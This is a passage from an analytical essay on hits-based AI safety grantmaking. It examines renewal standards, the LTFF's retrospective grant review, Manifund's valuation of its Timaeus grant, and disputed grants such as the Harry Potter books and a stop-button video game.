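If the hypothetical applicant had written 6% instead of 3%, the project would have looked twice as valuable, and nobody could have shown that the number was wrong. A project with a 6% chance of success fails 94% of the time, so its failure would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. Applicants can exaggerate the size of a hit just as easily. An honest applicant can therefore lose to a less honest one, and is also hurt if funders respond by discounting everyone's claims.

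Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* acknowledges that applicants have an incentive to "pitch themselves aggressively", which often makes evaluation adversarial, and that there are few reliable signs of a good grant that applicants can't game. Similarly, Habryka thought in 2019 that he learned much more from working with someone on a problem for a few hours than from an interview in which they were trying to impress him.

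An honest applicant's best defence is to rely on claims that other people can check, such as the public code, the reference and the first month's test in the invented proposal. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators show an application to outside references, and Manifund publishes its proposals, so someone who knows the work may well read any exaggerated claim about it.

### Asking for a second grant

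Gleave explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session that the higher bar for renewals follows from hits-based giving. A fund that accepts likely failures will still not want to renew a grant that clearly isn't working. When it makes a first grant, it doesn't know whether the project is one of the few that will succeed. If nothing promising has happened six months later, a hit is less likely, but funding another six months costs the same.

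The fund would renew a grant if the applicant had made strong progress and independent work was still the best option for them. Robert Miles, the video maker it first funded in 2019, met that standard in 2020. Most grants were unlikely to be renewed, because many paid for a one-off project or a career change. In 2019, for example, Habryka recommended a grant to a researcher who had just left an AI research group, mainly to give her time to find the right role. He warned that if she applied again in six months for money to do independent research, he would spend far more time reading her work first.

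Someone reapplying should compare their results with what the first proposal predicted, including any test the project failed. They should link to work that other people have used, and explain why the project would not be better done within an organisation. They should also explain any change of direction, but it needn't count against them, since Bloom's most useful work was not what he had first planned. The guest manager advised people whose first application failed to treat even a rejection without feedback as a signal to rethink the project, get comments elsewhere and apply again.

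### One career

A fund that makes 100 grants, each with a 5% chance of being a hit, will almost certainly get at least one. A researcher who lives on six-month grants for five years gets ten, and with the same odds has a 60% chance of never producing a hit. One grantee's success can make up for the fund's failed grants, but it doesn't help the researchers whose projects failed.

Failure may also harm the researcher. Gleave thought independent work was an especially poor choice for someone who might later want a conventional career. Habryka said he was pretty worried about whether people could sustain independent work, and that the fund had found no great solution.

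Waiting for a decision is risky. EA Funds recognises that people who can't get money in time may have to take a secure job or start a PhD instead. In its first round of 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay most grants by the end of April. It offered a faster route for urgent cases, but with lower odds of success.

Applying to several funders helps, but they could all run short of money at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that several of the field's main donors were heavily exposed to such a fall. One person replied that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would be higher if anything. If that happened, a researcher could lose their funding just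 as AI companies stopped hiring.

The stopping point in the invented proposal makes the conflict between fund and researcher worse. It saves the fund $38,000 if the first test fails, but it leaves the researcher without an income after a month, and so with a strong incentive to call the results ambiguous. The researcher should therefore ask to keep two months' pay if the project stops early. That would raise the expected cost from $26,000 to $32,500, and the hit would have to be worth about $1.1 million, still well below the $1.5 million needed without a stopping point.

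The researcher can also apply before leaving a job, and choose a project that will give them skills and published work even if the main idea fails. Even then, a grant that is a reasonable bet for the fund may be too risky for someone with no savings to accept.

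## Have the grants paid off, or was the money wasted?

Sempere's 2021 review covers two whole rounds of LTFF grants, those of November 2018 and April 2019, rather than a selection. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. He then judged whether the project had achieved its original purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

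| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but the first two rows contain 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%. Including the five omitted grants gives 11 of 28, or 39%, though that counts grants he never assessed as failures. The successful grants received 41% of the money across the 23 grants, or 33% across all 28. Of the 17 grants he could find out about, 65% succeeded. If all 11 unjudged grants turned out well, the success rate across all 28 would be 79%.

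Finding little public information about a grantee is weak evidence that the grant was wasted. Sempere was at first inclined to think such grantees had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The successes are uncertain too. Sempere rated the grant to Robert Miles as more successful than expected because average views of Miles's videos had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. He also rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful, but Sempere doesn't read Russian and relied largely on the organiser's word. Readers can't check most of his other verdicts, which he kept private because a mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

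He also found that grantees did significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. This supports funding people with a track record. But someone who has been doing the work unpaid is more likely to have carried on without the grant, and people who can't afford to work unpaid never build a track record.

### Why the success rate settles so little

Sempere was partly disappointed by the rate, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The commenter who worried that the fund might be filtering out outliers first thought that so many successes meant it wasn't taking enough risk.

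Sempere replied that failures should encourage a funder only in unusual circumstances. Suppose the available grants are "golden tickets", "sure things" and "duds", and the sure things are worth much less than the average gamble. A funder with few successes may then be correctly choosing gambles over sure things. But if grants range more smoothly from slightly to enormously useful, a run of failures is a bad sign. Sempere is right, because failures don't show that a funder is good at finding hits.

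Successes also don't show that the hits were large enough to justify the total spending. Imagine two funds that each make 23 grants of equal size. In one, 11 grants succeed (48%) and each does good worth twice its cost, so the fund does slightly less good than it spends. In the other, a single grant succeeds (4%) and does good worth 100 times its cost, so the fund does more than four times as much good as it spends.

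Sempere's categories can't be used to distinguish these funds, because he judged each grant against its own aims. A small project that exceeded modest hopes ranks above an ambitious one that fell a little short. As a commenter pointed out, his table is consistent with one grant having produced 99% of the total value, so a donor needs to know how much good the best grants did.

### Did one grant repay Manifund's whole programme?

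Manifund has tried to quantify the success of its best grant. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The project grew into an organisation called Timaeus, which raised $599,700 that year. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that also drew staff from the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) confirms the figure and describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

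Manifund (2026) estimated what its $143,000 stake in Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, the stake would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regrantors had given to all their projects combined.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. It also depends on counting the whole $160 million, although $52 million of it is conditional on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

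| Share credited to Timaeus | Value of Manifund's stake, counting $160 million | Value counting only the $108 million base |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

Timaeus needs about 14% of the credit for the full grant, or just over 20% for the base alone, to cover the $5.2 million. Manifund considers its 20% figure conservative, and it is by headcount, since four of the seven founders listed in Resolution's launch announcement came from Timaeus. But Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, came from the AI Security Institute, and he may have been the main reason Coefficient Giving funded it.

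The startup comparison also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares each year, but doesn't say how large that fraction was. If new funders took 10% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the original stake would shrink to 73% of its size (0.9³), worth $5.6 million. If they took 20% each time, it would be worth $3.9 million, and the grant would no longer repay the programme.

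Some of the 53-fold return also comes from growth in the field's total funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. An organisation that kept the same share of that spending would have received about six times as much.

A more basic problem is that the size of a grant doesn't measure how much good it does. Resolution's $160 million is evidence in Timaeus's favour, because it shows that a funder with specialist staff thought Resolution's researchers were worth a very large bet. But Manifund's calculation will still show a 53-fold return even if Resolution discovers nothing useful.

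The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review written for Manifund, judged that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that the early money brought the organisation into existence several months sooner. But its founder, Jesse Hoogland, was "pretty sure" that the grant had played a significant role in winning later funding, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why. Manifund therefore bought a head start and some credibility, which would have to be worth about 36 times what the regrantors paid for them to repay the whole programme. Manifund argues that months matter a great deal when AI is advancing so fast, which could be true, but only if the research itself turns out to matter.

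Manifund chose this example, like Bloom and Neuronpedia, after seeing how its grants had turned out. The estimate of this grant's value is very rough, and the most impressive of several hundred rough estimates is probably too high. If the grant really did more good than the whole programme cost, though, it doesn't matter how Manifund found it, since the other grants could cancel the gain only by doing harm.

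Richardson also reviewed three grants that seemed less suitable for regranting. One regrantor gave $200,000 for a confidential AI benchmark, which Richardson worried might speed up the development of more powerful AI. Another gave $250,000 to a project at the organisation he directed. He disputed Richardson's criticism, partly because the project had launched only two weeks earlier. A third gave $100,000 to a policy group that may have been growing too fast. Manifund's main concern was that established organisations could raise money elsewhere, and it did not call these bad grants. The three cost $550,000, while Richardson's three favourites, including Timaeus, cost $189,000, which is awkward for a programme whose case rests on small, early bets.

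### The Harry Potter books

Critics of the LTFF have usually targeted individual grants. In April 2019 its managers recommended $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that teaches scientific reasoning. About 650 medallists at two mathematics olympiads were to receive it as a prize, at roughly $43 each.

One critic argued that the grant had far less evidence behind it than effective altruism demands. The critic said there were cheaper and more relevant books for interesting the students in effective altruism, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, olympiad medallists seemed to the critic to need it less than almost anyone.

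Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will do the most good, without limiting themselves to evidence they can easily communicate to others, and then put real effort into explaining their reasons and looking for counter-arguments. Others defended the choice of book, saying they wanted the students to think more clearly about the long-term future, not to join a movement. The applicant said that the olympiad organisers had agreed to the prize partly because they had read the novel themselves.

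Habryka's principle is right for choosing grants, because ignoring useful knowledge that a manager can't easily put into words makes the decision worse. But donors can't distinguish that kind of knowledge from enthusiasm, and Habryka's account left room for doubt. He didn't know the applicant, had received no strong endorsement of the team, and called its competence the weakest link in the argument. A funder that asks donors for this much trust owes them a later check on the results. A short survey of the medallists after a few years would have provided one at little cost.

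The Long-Term Future Fund never paid for the books. According to its payout page, a private donor paid for them instead, before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to approve the grant. The dispute is fair evidence of how the fund's managers reasoned, but the $28,000 doesn't count as money the fund wasted.

### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the LTFF approved $100,000 for a small company to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, Nicolae searched for the game and found no mention of it outside the fund's own record (*Review of Past Grants*, 2024). Nicolae argued that the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations, and that Miles's videos had already explained the problem clearly.

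The main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again. They explained that good opportunities had been extremely hard to find in mid-2022, when money was abundant, partly because of FTX. Most early-stage ventures fail, and $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates.

Comparing the grants with cataract surgery is fair for a donor deciding where to give, but unfair to the managers, who had promised donors that they would spend the money on the long-term future. The managers' grants should instead be compared with the best other grants within the fund's remit, including ones they could have made later. The abundance of money in 2022 is therefore only a partial excuse, because the fund could have saved some of it. FTX collapsed later that year, and the standard for new grants rose. The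 managers could hardly have predicted that, but a shortage of good proposals is a reason to wait as well as to accept weaker ones.

A commenter drew a more useful distinction between two risks. Nobody can reliably predict whether a game will change what people think about AI, so a hits-based funder should accept that risk. But whether the game gets made at all shouldn't be much of a gamble. One of the LTFF's managers believed that the developer had put in the promised hours, but the fund had paid without tying any of the money to results. The manager said that the fund would now try to set such conditions for a similar grant, although agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. The extra time seems worth it for a $100,000 grant, since holding back half the money until there was a playable version could have halved the loss.

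Even a finished game might have been hard to judge. *Universal Paperclips*, in which an AI turns everything into paperclips, drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One person in the discussion knew of nobody it had led into AI safety. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it would have been worth funding at $100,000 or more. A fund can't expect its hits to be obvious when well-informed people disagree about whether such a popular game was one.

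Nicolae claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse, including independent researchers who had published no papers. The post included no count or list, and one of the LTFF's managers asked to see the cases to compare them with the fund's internal progress reports. Donors can learn very little about hundreds of grants from the worst example a critic chooses, and Manifund's choice of its best examples has the same problem.

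### Reputational harm

Some critics thought the game had done damage beyond the $100,000. One said such grants had made them question whether they identified with effective altruism. Another guessed that work on the long-term future accounted for perhaps 20% of the movement's funding and 80% of its reputational risk, and feared that global health and animal welfare charities were losing donations as a result.

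Defenders replied that a grant can look silly to outsiders without harming anyone, unlike the fraud at FTX. A fund that avoided every grant that might be mocked would also avoid many of the neglected ideas that a hits-based funder exists to support.

That is a good reason not to let outsiders veto grants, but it doesn't eliminate the harm. If the story put off a single donor who would have given $100,000 to a good charity, it did as much damage as wasting the grant itself. Other charities would bear much of that loss, so the fund has too little incentive to consider it. Nobody in the argument had figures for lost donations, so the size of the harm is unknown.

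The critics also had a point about how people justify such grants. We can imagine a game inspiring someone who later makes a breakthrough in AI safety, but we can just as easily imagine it convincing a talented person that the whole field is ridiculous. Neither story is evidence until someone estimates how likely it is.

### When nothing counts as a mistake

One critic asked, "if nothing is a mistake, how can the fund learn from mistakes?" This objection is more serious than the complaints about particular grants, because a funder that expects most grants to fail can excuse any failure as a gamble. Unless the funder says in advance what result would show that its approach isn't working, donors can't tell whether it is choosing its gambles well.

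People raised this problem soon after Karnofsky published his essay. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) worried that with poor selection the approach might amount to random giving, and that its famous successes might reflect survivorship bias. He offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a study. One version would have examined whether the largest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 justified everything those foundations had spent. In a later design, people would have ranked 40 grants from hits-based and evidence-based funders without seeing the funders' names. The project ended in August 2017 because most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants. Manifund and the LTFF publish such records, so that obstacle is much smaller for them.

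In the 2024 discussion, a commenter suggested spending about 2% of the LTFF's money on an outside evaluator. At an assumed $1 million a year, that would provide $60,000 to review three years of grants. Gooen thought 2% to 8% would be reasonable, but doubted funders would want to pay it. Two percent of everything the LTFF has granted is about $700,000, or roughly $850 per grant. That would pay for a day or two of skilled work on each grant, which should be enough to contact the grantee, check what they produced and pick out the possible hits for closer study. The evaluation would be worth the money if its lessons made the remaining 98% just over 2% more effective.

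The same commenter wanted funders to label their hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could reclassify an ordinary failure as a bold bet. EA Funds had used the LTFF's grants to independent researchers as an example of high-risk giving, but a label that broad doesn't help much. A manager could instead write down what would count as a hit for each grant and how likely it was. If managers estimated a 5% chance of a hit for each of 200 grants, they should expect about ten hits. Getting only one would be strong evidence that their estimates had been far too optimistic.

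The LTFF's managers largely accepted the case for evaluation. One said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results, and thought such work should be a priority for the second half of 2024. The video game's evaluator said that better public reviews would be among the first things to do with more time. In 2019 Habryka had planned to evaluate past grants mainly when recipients reapplied. This saves work but misses grantees who don't reapply, who may include both those with nothing to show and those whose success got them a job.

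No systematic public review of the LTFF's later grants seems to have appeared before the fund announced its closure. EA Funds describes the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as "tolerant of failure", so its donors will face the same problem in judging whether grants paid off. The promised quarterly reports will help only if they cover what earlier grants achieved as well as where the new money went.
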